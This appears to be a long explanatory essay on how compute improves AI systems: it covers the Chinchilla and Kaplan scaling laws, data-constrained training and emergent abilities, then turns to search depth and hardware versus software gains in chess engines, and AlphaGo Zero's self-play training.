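| 10²³ FLOP, only the model enlarged | 90 billion | 184 billion | 0.075 | 0.158 | 2.050 |

Enlarging only the model still achieves most of the improvement. It reaches the loss that 6.4 times the compute would give with the best split, so it wastes about a third of the new compute budget. The waste grows quickly with model size. A model a hundred times larger, trained on the same text, reaches only the loss that 19 times the compute would give with the best split. Even an infinitely large model would reach only the loss that 56 times the compute would give, because the data term would still be 0.158.

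With the best split, the part of the loss above E shrinks by about a third with every tenfold increase in compute, so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. This rate isn't directly comparable to Kaplan's much slower one, because Kaplan's formula had no E and so described the whole loss.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by using about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied set of language tasks, it scored 65.1 percent, compared with 54.4. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

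Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimiser improved the results, so the split between model size and training text probably does not explain the whole difference. The comparison also included only one pair of models at this scale.

Many developers now train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to use. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios as high as 2,000. If the formula holds at that ratio, 10²² FLOP would train a 0.9-billion-parameter model to a loss of 2.254. The best split between parameters and tokens could reach that loss with less than a fifth of the compute, but each token from the small model would cost about a tenth as much as one from the 9-billion-parameter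 model. A developer who expects heavy use may well prefer the small model. The scores of such models therefore understate what the same training compute could achieve.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. Hoffmann's team suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan's team had used one long learning-rate schedule for all their models, so a short run ended before its learning rate had fallen much, and its loss was higher than it could have been.

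This turned out to be a minor cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method one step at a time. The table shows their results on one of two collections of web text. The last column, calculated from the exponent, shows how much the best model size grows when compute grows a hundredfold.

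| Method | Exponent for model size | Growth in best size |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.84 | 47 times |
| Also counting the final layer's compute | 0.71 | 26 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Also matching the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 | 14 times |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 | 10 times |

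The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It uses a large share of a small model's compute but little of a large one's. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed extra text to complete it. This made the best amount of data look too high for small amounts of compute, and seem to grow too slowly as compute increased.

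In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers, which make up much of a small model. When Pearce and Song left the embeddings out of the Chinchilla formula and looked only at models of Kaplan's sizes, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

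Both explanations involve errors that were large for small models and shrank as the models grew. Such errors change the slope of the curve that forecasters extend to models thousands of times larger. The Chinchilla result has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that its main conclusions hold under three ways of counting the models' parameters. The exact formula is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of joining the terms for size and data. On one large set of runs, this roughly halved the errors within the fitted range but barely improved the predictions furthest outside it.

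### Why loss falls as models grow

These fits don't explain why loss follows a power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look for the reason in how a network stores concepts. A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. We can think of a concept as a direction in this m-dimensional space, where at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288, but it had to represent about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and many abstract concepts as well. Some directions therefore had to overlap, which researchers call superposition, and so each concept adds a little noise to the others.

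Liu, Liu and Gore built a small artificial model in which they could control the overlap. With weak superposition, the model stores the most common concepts cleanly and drops the others. The loss then comes from the missing concepts and follows a power law only if the concepts' frequencies do, much as in Hutter's model of rare cases. With strong superposition, the model stores every concept and the loss comes from the noise.

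Doubling the width halves the noise, almost regardless of how common each concept is. This is because the squared overlap between two random directions of length 1 averages 1/m, where m is the width. If the space is rotated so that the first direction lies along an axis, the overlap is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/m.

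Real models seem to be in the strong regime. The team examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. The overlaps shrank as 1/m, and the loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted value of 1. The exponent from Chinchilla's data was 0.88.

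This also fits the exponent for parameters. A transformer has about 12 × layers × m² parameters, so if the number of layers grows in proportion to the width m, N grows as m³. A loss that falls as 1/m then falls as N^(−1/3), which is close to the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) extends the idea by fitting Chinchilla's results with separate terms that fall as 1/width, 1/layers and D^(−1/3).

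The theory also predicts a limit. Once the width equals the size of the vocabulary, every token can have its own direction, and the power law for width breaks down. GPT-3 would have to be about four times as wide to reach that limit, and if its number of layers grew in proportion, it would have roughly 12 trillion parameters. A larger vocabulary would raise the limit. Abstract concepts might raise it too, since the tests on real models looked only at tokens. More data would still help a model at the limit, because the data term is separate.

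### When text runs short

The Chinchilla split of compute between model size and training text requires more text as compute grows. Kim and colleagues cite growth of about fourfold a year in pre-training compute but only 3 percent a year in web text. When compute quadruples, the Chinchilla split needs twice as much text. Forecasters disagree about when public text will run out, but experiments already show the effects of reusing text.

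Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some of which saw the same text hundreds of times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. To describe how the value of repetition fades, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

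D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula to 100 billion different tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,048 billion |
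| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,489 billion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 billion |

Repeating a collection of text can therefore increase its effective size by a factor of 16 at most, and most of that benefit comes from the early repetitions. Adding computer code to the training text also helped, at best as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

The formula probably predicts too low a loss after very many passes, because the actual loss eventually rises again. With too many passes, a model overfits, meaning it learns the particular training text at the expense of patterns that apply to new text. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most such runs from their fit. They suspected that stronger regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) could prevent the rise.

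Kim and colleagues tested this by fixing the text at 200 million tokens and allowing unlimited compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they had chosen the best number of passes for each. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss now kept falling as the model grew:

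L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The apparent limit on model size had come from a setting that suits plentiful text.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models with 300 million parameters separately and combined their predictions. Three models together already beat the new limit of 3.43, and the estimated loss for an unlimited number of them was 3.27 after tuning. If both the number of models and the size of each grow without limit, the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated loss. Separate models probably learn somewhat different patterns from the same text, which would explain why several small ones can do better than a single large one.

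A factor of 5.17 would cover a little over two years of the yearly doubling in text. It comes from very small collections of text, and Kim and colleagues only extrapolate to larger ones. Training many models and combining them is also more a change of method than an added resource. Still, their results show that developers can partly replace missing text with extra compute if they use that compute differently.

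### Lower loss and greater ability

Users care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Across the eight versions of GPT-3, loss fell smoothly, but arithmetic improved suddenly. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions right and less than 10 percent of three-digit ones. The version with 175 billion parameters got 100 percent of the two-digit additions right and 80 percent of the three-digit ones.

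Part of the jump may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has a 50 percent chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it answers only 6 percent of four-digit questions correctly. At 75 percent per digit it answers 32 percent correctly, and at 95 percent per digit, 81 percent. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like a late jump in correct answers.

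Some skills may really appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that a network learns knowledge and skills in separate chunks, starting with the ones it uses most. It learns each chunk abruptly, but the loss falls smoothly because it averages over a huge number of them. Suppose, for example, that a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, too little to notice on a chart, even though the model has gained a new skill.

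Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in test scores. The corrected formula gives losses of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of just over 1 percent, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. In 2021, forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed both forecasts in March 2022, though it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

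As language models grow, their average scores across many tests improve much more steadily than their scores on single tests. GPT-3's average score on 42 benchmarks rose fairly smoothly with model size, and faster when the prompt contained examples. Scaling laws can therefore help forecast general improvement, but they are of little use for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

### Pre-training since GPT-4.5

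OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet and presented it as a step forward in scaling up pre-training. In the company's own tests, it answered 62.5 percent of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. On a competition mathematics test, it scored 36.7 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.3 percent on the same test. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its improvement came from scale.

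GPT-4.5's high price was a drawback, and within two months of its release OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers and offer a cheaper one instead. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Larger pre-training runs still improved models, but for a time, spending the money in other ways seems to have improved them more.

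The Chinchilla formula predicts diminishing returns from more computing. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.109, while going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ lowers it by only 0.032 and takes a thousand times as much extra computing. The second figure is only a rough guide, because its budgets are far larger than those of the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used. It also doesn't measure how useful the improvement would be.

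Developers have kept increasing both compute, by about fivefold a year, and data, by about 2.5-fold, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. At these rates, text has so far kept up with the Chinchilla split, which needs about 2.2 times as much data for five times the compute. If that continued, the part of the loss above E would shrink by about a quarter every year. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post based on experience of training models, describes scaling as the foundation of the whole AI industry but warns that the gains are harder to get in practice than the simple formulas suggest. Text may also become the tighter constraint. At 10²⁵ FLOP with the best split, the data term makes up about half of the loss above E, and a larger model alone cannot reduce that half.

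## Deeper search in chess

A chess program can get stronger during a game by examining more positions before each move, whereas more text and parameters improve a language model before anyone uses it. Chess has a very long record of how much this test-time compute helps, because programs have played full games since 1957 and Elo ratings cover the whole period. Some old programs still run, so experimenters can run them on modern machines to measure the effect of the hardware separately.

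### How an engine looks ahead

A classical chess engine looks ahead at positions that could arise and evaluates them with a formula. Programmers measure this lookahead in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. In its simplest form, the formula counts the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9, and programmers add terms for things like king safety. The engine applies the formula to the positions at the end of its search and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

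Looking further ahead corrects mistakes in the evaluation. Suppose the engine can take a defended pawn with its queen. The move seems to win a pawn if the engine searches only one ply, but a two-ply search includes the opponent's reply, which takes the queen for a net loss of 8 points. A better evaluation formula might have caught the mistake without the extra ply by checking whether the pawn was defended, so search and evaluation can partly replace each other.

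Each further ply multiplies the work, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves. There are therefore 1,225 possible sequences of two plies and about 1.5 million of four. Engines skip most of these through alpha-beta pruning, which rejects a move once one reply refutes it, without examining the other replies. If the engine always tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions, and each ply multiplies the work by √35, or about 5.9. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a similar estimate by the chess writers Levy and Newborn, that an engine needs to be about six times as fast to search one ply deeper.

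If b is this multiplier and d the depth in plies, the engine visits about

N = b^d

positions, so its depth is log N / log b. If every ply adds g Elo points, then

rating = constant + (g / log b) · log N

If each extra ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions searched by 6 and adds 200 rating points, then ten times the compute adds 257 points and doubling it adds 77. Searching the third ply adds only 180 positions, while searching the ninth adds about 8.4 million.

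This logarithmic relation is the best case, because it holds only if the ninth ply is worth as much as the third and the program uses its extra speed to search deeper. Alan Turing's chess algorithm looked two moves ahead, and working out each move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes. A 2017 computer would take less than five milliseconds, according to Thompson and colleagues, but would choose the same moves.

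### Playing a program against itself

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested how much deeper search helped Belle, a chess machine he had built with Joe Condon that held the world computer championship. He had Belle play a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. Since the two were otherwise identical, any lasting difference in their results had to come from the extra depth.

In the first experiment, each extra ply between three and eight added an average of 246 rating points, with no sign of a decline. The three-ply version scored only 4 of 20 points against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a rating difference of 241. In the second experiment, six versions searching four to nine plies played one another. The average gain was 217 rating points per ply, and it seemed to shrink slightly from six plies. Grace, drawing on Levy and Newborn's account, puts the gain at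 around 200 points per ply up to a rating of 2000, roughly that of the best programs in 1980. She reports smaller gains beyond that rating and beyond seven plies.

These matches were too short to establish where the gains began to shrink. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed them and five later experiments and concluded that none had enough games to measure the gain per ply with confidence. By Heinz's formula, a score of 75 percent over 20 games has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, so the true expected score could easily be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, or a lead of 42 to 478 rating points.

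One of the later experiments weakly suggested that search makes up for missing knowledge. The chess machine Hitech gained 195 rating points per extra ply, while a version with less chess knowledge gained 232. But each match had only 16 games, so the difference could be due to chance.

Heinz estimated that a reliable test needs at least 1,000 games per match, and ran such a test with Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs of the time. The table shows the results for the version that searched one ply deeper.

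| Depths in plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

The gains at nine to twelve plies were smaller than those at six to eight, with 95 percent statistical confidence. The deeper version lost about as rarely as before, but many of its wins turned into draws. The smaller gains probably reflect a limit in chess itself, not in the Elo scale, which has no maximum. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game, and their ratings will be almost equal however much deeper one of them searches.

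Stockfish, a more recent engine, shows the same flattening over a much wider range. It is free and has been at or near the top of computer chess for more than a decade. A forum contributor who writes as Hippke played version 8, from 2016, against copies with half as much thinking time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) gives the resulting ratings, which the next table groups into steps of sixteen times the compute.

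| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| From 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 899 |
| From 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 403 |
| From 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 97 |

If strength rose with the logarithm of compute, the three gains would be equal. Individual halvings were noisy (one lost 53 points and the next 175), but the overall trend is far larger than the noise. The flattening also depends on the engine. The gain from a doubling fell below 70 points at around 1 million positions per move for Stockfish 8 and at around 4 million for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013.

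### The record from 1957 to 2019

Given these diminishing returns, chess programs' ratings have risen surprisingly steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power. The economist Neil Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for 31 programs, from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship. Computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million over the period, and every tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had expected a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase when it planned its hardware.

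A single chess program gains less and less strength as computing power increases. But programmers kept replacing old programs with new ones that made better use of larger machines, which probably explains why the historical trend stayed linear.

Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the programs' ratings. That figure includes the effect of any software progress that kept pace with compute, so better algorithms may have contributed more than the other 12 percent. In the chess data, compute grew about tenfold every seven years. Suppose a tenfold increase adds 120 points to an unchanged program, and seven years of better programming add another 120. Ratings would then rise 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute would account for all of the variation, even though half of the improvement came from programming.

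Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that more computing caused the gains. Engineers run tests which show that more computing improves results, and organisations are unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing that did not help. Both are good reasons to believe that computing matters, but neither shows how much of the 242 points an unchanged program would gain from more computing. The team also notes that the argument from testing may be weaker for chess since 1997, because the computers in use have become cheaper and programmers may have had less need to prove that extra computing improved play.

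For Go, a board game with far more possible moves, the same method gives 246 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The close match with chess may be a coincidence, since the Go ratings were converted from players' ranks and handicaps. Compute explains 49 percent of the variation in Go, much less than in chess, and the programs are typically about 400 points from the trend line, compared with 180 in chess. One likely reason is that a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, considerably improved Go programs from 2006 without a matching increase in compute.

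Historical ratings also make it hard to separate the effects of hardware and software. Levy and Newborn credited hardware with 200 points for each extra ply it made possible between 1978 and 1989, which adds up to as much as the best programs gained and leaves almost nothing for better software. Grace finds this implausible, partly because a later engine, Rybka, improved by about 200 points between versions running on equal hardware. Grace estimates that hardware produced roughly half of the progress in chess, though the data are very noisy.

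A 2008 jump in chess program ratings shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of faster hardware and better software. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which had tracked the best programs since 1984, moved some of its tests to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the jump at about four years of progress at the usual rate. Hardware explains part of it, since the average program on the list gained 120 points from the new computers. But ratings also rose sharply on other lists that had not changed their computers, which suggests that better software contributed too.

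### Christiano's proposal

A cleaner test is to run old engines on new computers and new engines on old ones. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for such an experiment because he wanted to know how quickly software might improve if far more research went into it. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides the progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

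Measuring the third factor takes two comparisons. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds the least compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to match it. Suppose the new engine can win with 1 percent of the old machine's compute, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute. The new software then reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. The difference comes from the software's adaptation to bigger computers, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

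Christiano warned that the match on old hardware somewhat understates software progress, since few people still try to write the best engine for slow computers. He also wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables, the stored moves and results that a program looks up instead of calculating. Large computers produced many of them, so they would bring modern computing power into a test of old hardware.

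One commenter objected that chess is a poor guide to AI in general, because people study it for its long, steady progress, whereas some other problems went from impossible to easy after a single discovery. This limits what the experiment could show about other fields, but the experiment is still useful for separating the three factors within chess.

### What Hippke measured

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that Stockfish 8, a modern engine, would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to reach that level in 1997. The following year, Hippke revised the 1994 date to about 1997 after measuring how many positions per second Stockfish examined on old computers, instead of relying on general processor ratings. Programs written at the time did not reach that level on personal computers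 until around 2006, so the better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Good home computers became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish over those years, and with eight times the compute, version 3 gained 189 rating points. The two versions are 379 points apart on an independent rating list, so faster hardware closed about half of the gap.

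That figure depends heavily on the choice of ratings. When Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones, the gap between versions 3 and 13 is 631 points, and hardware's share falls to 30 percent. But games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. The figure of 379 may also be too large for these games. Eight times the compute is three doublings, and 32 times is five. If the first three doublings gained 189 points, the last two would have to gain 190 to close the gap, which would mean increasing rather than diminishing returns. If the last two gained no more per doubling than the first three, the whole gap would be at most 315 points, and hardware's share at least 60 percent.

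In a test of the other direction, Stockfish 13 needed to search 375,000 positions a move to play evenly with Stockfish 3 searching 10 million. That is about 27 times fewer, close to the earlier factor of 32, so there is little sign over these eight years of software improvements that help only on bigger machines. But the test had only ten games, and all the Stockfish comparisons used fast games of 30 seconds or less.

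The other old engine, Rebel 6, dates from the mid-1990s and was rated 2415 on a Pentium 90, a personal computer of the time. Hippke first ran 1,000 games between Rebel and Stockfish on modern hardware, and Rebel lost them all. This showed that Stockfish was better but not by how much, because any large enough gap would produce the same result. Hippke then ran 1,911 games on rented computers at about 17.5 million positions a move, and Rebel drew 18 and won none. That put Rebel 941 points below Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty of 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3630, so Rebel's rating came to 2689.

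Rebel gained 274 rating points from about 200 times the compute. The gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish 13 on the new one was 1,215 points, so the hardware closed 23 percent of it. Uncertainty in the match result alone means the share could be anywhere from 17 to 28 percent. Rebel's rating of 2415 also comes from a 1996 Swedish list and Stockfish's 3630 from a modern one, and points on the two lists may not be quite equivalent.

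Memory is another possible source of error. Hippke gave both engines 128 megabytes, more than most computers had in the mid-1990s, and kept memory constant when simulating slower machines. The amount of memory seems to change modern Stockfish's rating by only a few points, but the effect could be larger for an engine running on a real 1995 computer.

### Which change to count first

The results fit into a table of two engines and two machines, but nobody measured Stockfish 13 on the old machine. That cell instead uses a figure for Stockfish 8 searching roughly 90,000 positions per move, the number Hippke assigns to the Pentium 90.

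| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2870 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

Going from Rebel on the old machine to Stockfish on the new one gains 1,215 points, but hardware's share of that gain depends on which change comes first. If the hardware changes first, Rebel gains 274 points from the new machine and replacing it with Stockfish adds 941, so hardware accounts for 23 percent of the gain. If the software changes first, Stockfish gains 455 points over Rebel on the old machine and the new machine adds 760, so hardware accounts for 63 percent.

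The 63 percent is probably too high, because the step from 2870 to 3630 also includes the improvement from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 13. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 with 20,000 positions a move was about as strong as Rebel with 16 million, so its rating at 20,000 was around 2690. If its rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, from there to 3630 at 17.5 million positions, it would be about 2900 at 90,000. The true rating at 90,000 is probably higher, because real curves flatten, and would be near 3060 if the curve had the same shape as Stockfish 8's. Hardware's share when counted last would then be between 47 and 60 percent, at least twice its 23 percent share when counted first.

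The order matters because the two engines gain different amounts from the same increase in speed. Rebel gained about 120 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and Stockfish 13 gained about 320 over a similar range. With the corrected figures, the new machine alone adds 274 points and the new software alone adds 485 to 645. Together they add 1,215, so roughly 300 to 450 points come only from having both. This remainder corresponds to Christiano's third factor, and any rule for dividing it between hardware and software is a convention.

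The compute-equivalent gain of the software also changes with the level of play. Stockfish 13 needs about 1/800 of the compute to match Rebel on the modern machine, a gain of 800. To match Stockfish 13 on the modern machine, Rebel would have to make up 941 points. At 120 points for every tenfold increase in compute, that would take about 70 million times as much, and more if its gains continued to shrink. This estimate is a long extrapolation because nobody could run that match, but it shows that a single factor is a poor measure of the difference between these two engines.

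### Why 88, 50 and 23 percent can all be right

| Share credited to compute | Comparison | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 31 programs from 1957 to 2019, mostly on computers of their time | Variation in ratings that follows computing power |
| About 50% | Stockfish 3 with 8 times the compute, against Stockfish 13 | Part of a gap of 379 points that opened over 8 years |
| 23% | Rebel 6 with about 200 times the compute, against Stockfish 13 | Part of a gap of 1,215 points that opened over about 25 years |

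The 88 percent describes how closely strength and computing power rose together, without separating out the effect of programmers' improvements over the same period. On the historical trend line, 200 times the compute goes with about 555 more points. Rebel gained 274, about half of that, so in this comparison the other half would have to come from programs that made better use of the faster machines.

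The Stockfish and Rebel experiments both kept the old program unchanged, but they covered different lengths of time. An old engine gains less and less from each increase in speed, while its successors keep improving, so hardware's share of the improvement falls as the gap in years grows. Hippke fitted a curve to several engines and estimated a share of about 50 percent over 10 years and 22 percent over 25.

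Which figure to use depends on the question. Rebel's 274 points indicates how much a finished program would gain from new computers, while the estimate of 570 to 730 points for Stockfish 13 indicates how much today's program would lose on an old computer. The historical slope of 242 points comes from a period when computers kept getting more powerful and programmers kept adapting to them, so it would be a poor forecast if either stopped.

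### Neural networks in today's engines

Unlike Rebel, Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with a small neural network, which replaced a handwritten formula in version 12, released in September 2020. Training the network takes a lot of compute before the game, so Hippke's 77 percent for software includes some of the benefit of modern computing power. Christiano had wanted to use a version from before the change for this kind of comparison.

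The network helped most when thinking time was short. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), version 12 was 168 points stronger than version 11 in short games, 105 in long games and 90 in very long ones. Version 18, from January 2026, has a better network and leads version 11 by 395 points in short games but by 225 in very long ones. By contrast, Stockfish's lead over the older Rebel grew with compute. The network may help less in long games because a good evaluation captures some of what a deeper search would find, and the engine has time for that search anyway. Draws between very strong engines probably also shrink the rating differences in long games.

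Stored knowledge has become less important by comparison. Hippke thought the largest endgame tables were worth about 50 points. *Useful data* records tests of a development version of Stockfish 10 in which tables covering up to six pieces added about 11 points at the slower of two speeds.

Better software can also let an engine play equally well with less compute. Stockfish's developers report that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. Version 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, and its release notes describe it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers. Version 19 gained up to 44 points in tests against version 18, and Stockfish still wins the main engine championships.

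Stockfish's main rival in the finals of 2023 was Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network that learned chess by playing against itself. Large networks need more computing for each position, so they are less suited to slow machines. In Hippke's 2020 tests, Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a processor from the 1990s. The two approaches have partly merged, because Stockfish's developers now use a Leela network to score the hundreds of billions of positions on which they train their own network. Researchers have also trained a network on Stockfish's evaluations that reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games without any explicit search. Computing done in training can therefore replace much of the computing that older engines needed during the game.

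## Longer self-play training in Go and Hex

A program that plays against itself produces its own training data, so its developers can get more data just by adding compute. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that people wrote, and Stockfish's network learns from another engine's evaluations. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing itself, starting from random moves. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

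### How the program learns from its own games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built the program around a single neural network. For any board position, the network gives a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves to a position that the search has not yet examined, evaluates it with the network, and includes the result in the averages for the moves that led there.
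2. The program picks a move according to how often the simulations tried each one, and continues until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates move closer to the real results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, it takes over and produces the next 25,000 games.

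At each point in a simulation, the search chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore tries moves that the network favours early on, but it keeps trying only moves that lead to good positions.

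Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60 percent and another 10 percent. If the positions after the second move turn out better, that move might get 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then pushes its probability from 10 percent towards 62.5 percent, its share of the simulations. The next search starts from a better guess and wastes fewer simulations on weak moves, so it can find further improvements.

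For each position, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and π is the share of simulations that each move received. A small extra term keeps the parameters from growing too large. In Banko and Brill's experiment, text that classifiers had labelled themselves eventually made accuracy worse. Self-play is less exposed to this problem because the rules of Go determine who won, however badly both sides played.

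The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Self-play may also work outside games. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), models trained only on self-play data improved at predicting real text, images and music, and their improvement followed a power law in compute.

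### What training, search and design added to AlphaGo Zero

The first full training run took three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The second run took 40 days and 29 million games, and used a network with 40 blocks of layers instead of 20. Each evaluation by the larger network takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the second run used roughly 12 times as much compute for its games.

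The program from the 40-day run reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. The three-day program won all 100 of its games against that version, so its expected score was probably at least 97 percent, which corresponds to a lead of at least about 600 points. That puts the three-day program at about 4,340 or higher, so the longer training and larger network together added at most about 840 points. This estimate is rough because the 100-game match allowed much more thinking time than the games behind the ratings.

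Without any search, the network from the 40-day run had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 points. Judging by the program's speed during training, five seconds allows roughly 10,000 to 20,000 simulations, so the average gain was about 500 points for each tenfold increase in search. The first increases probably added more than the later ones, as in chess.

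Silver and colleagues also measured the effects of two design changes. They trained four networks on the same set of games, so the amount and quality of the data could not explain the differences between the networks.

| Change | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Five seconds of search per move, added to the finished network | 2,130 |
| About 12 times the training compute, with a larger network | At most about 840 |
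| Residual layers, which let information skip past a layer | More than 600 |
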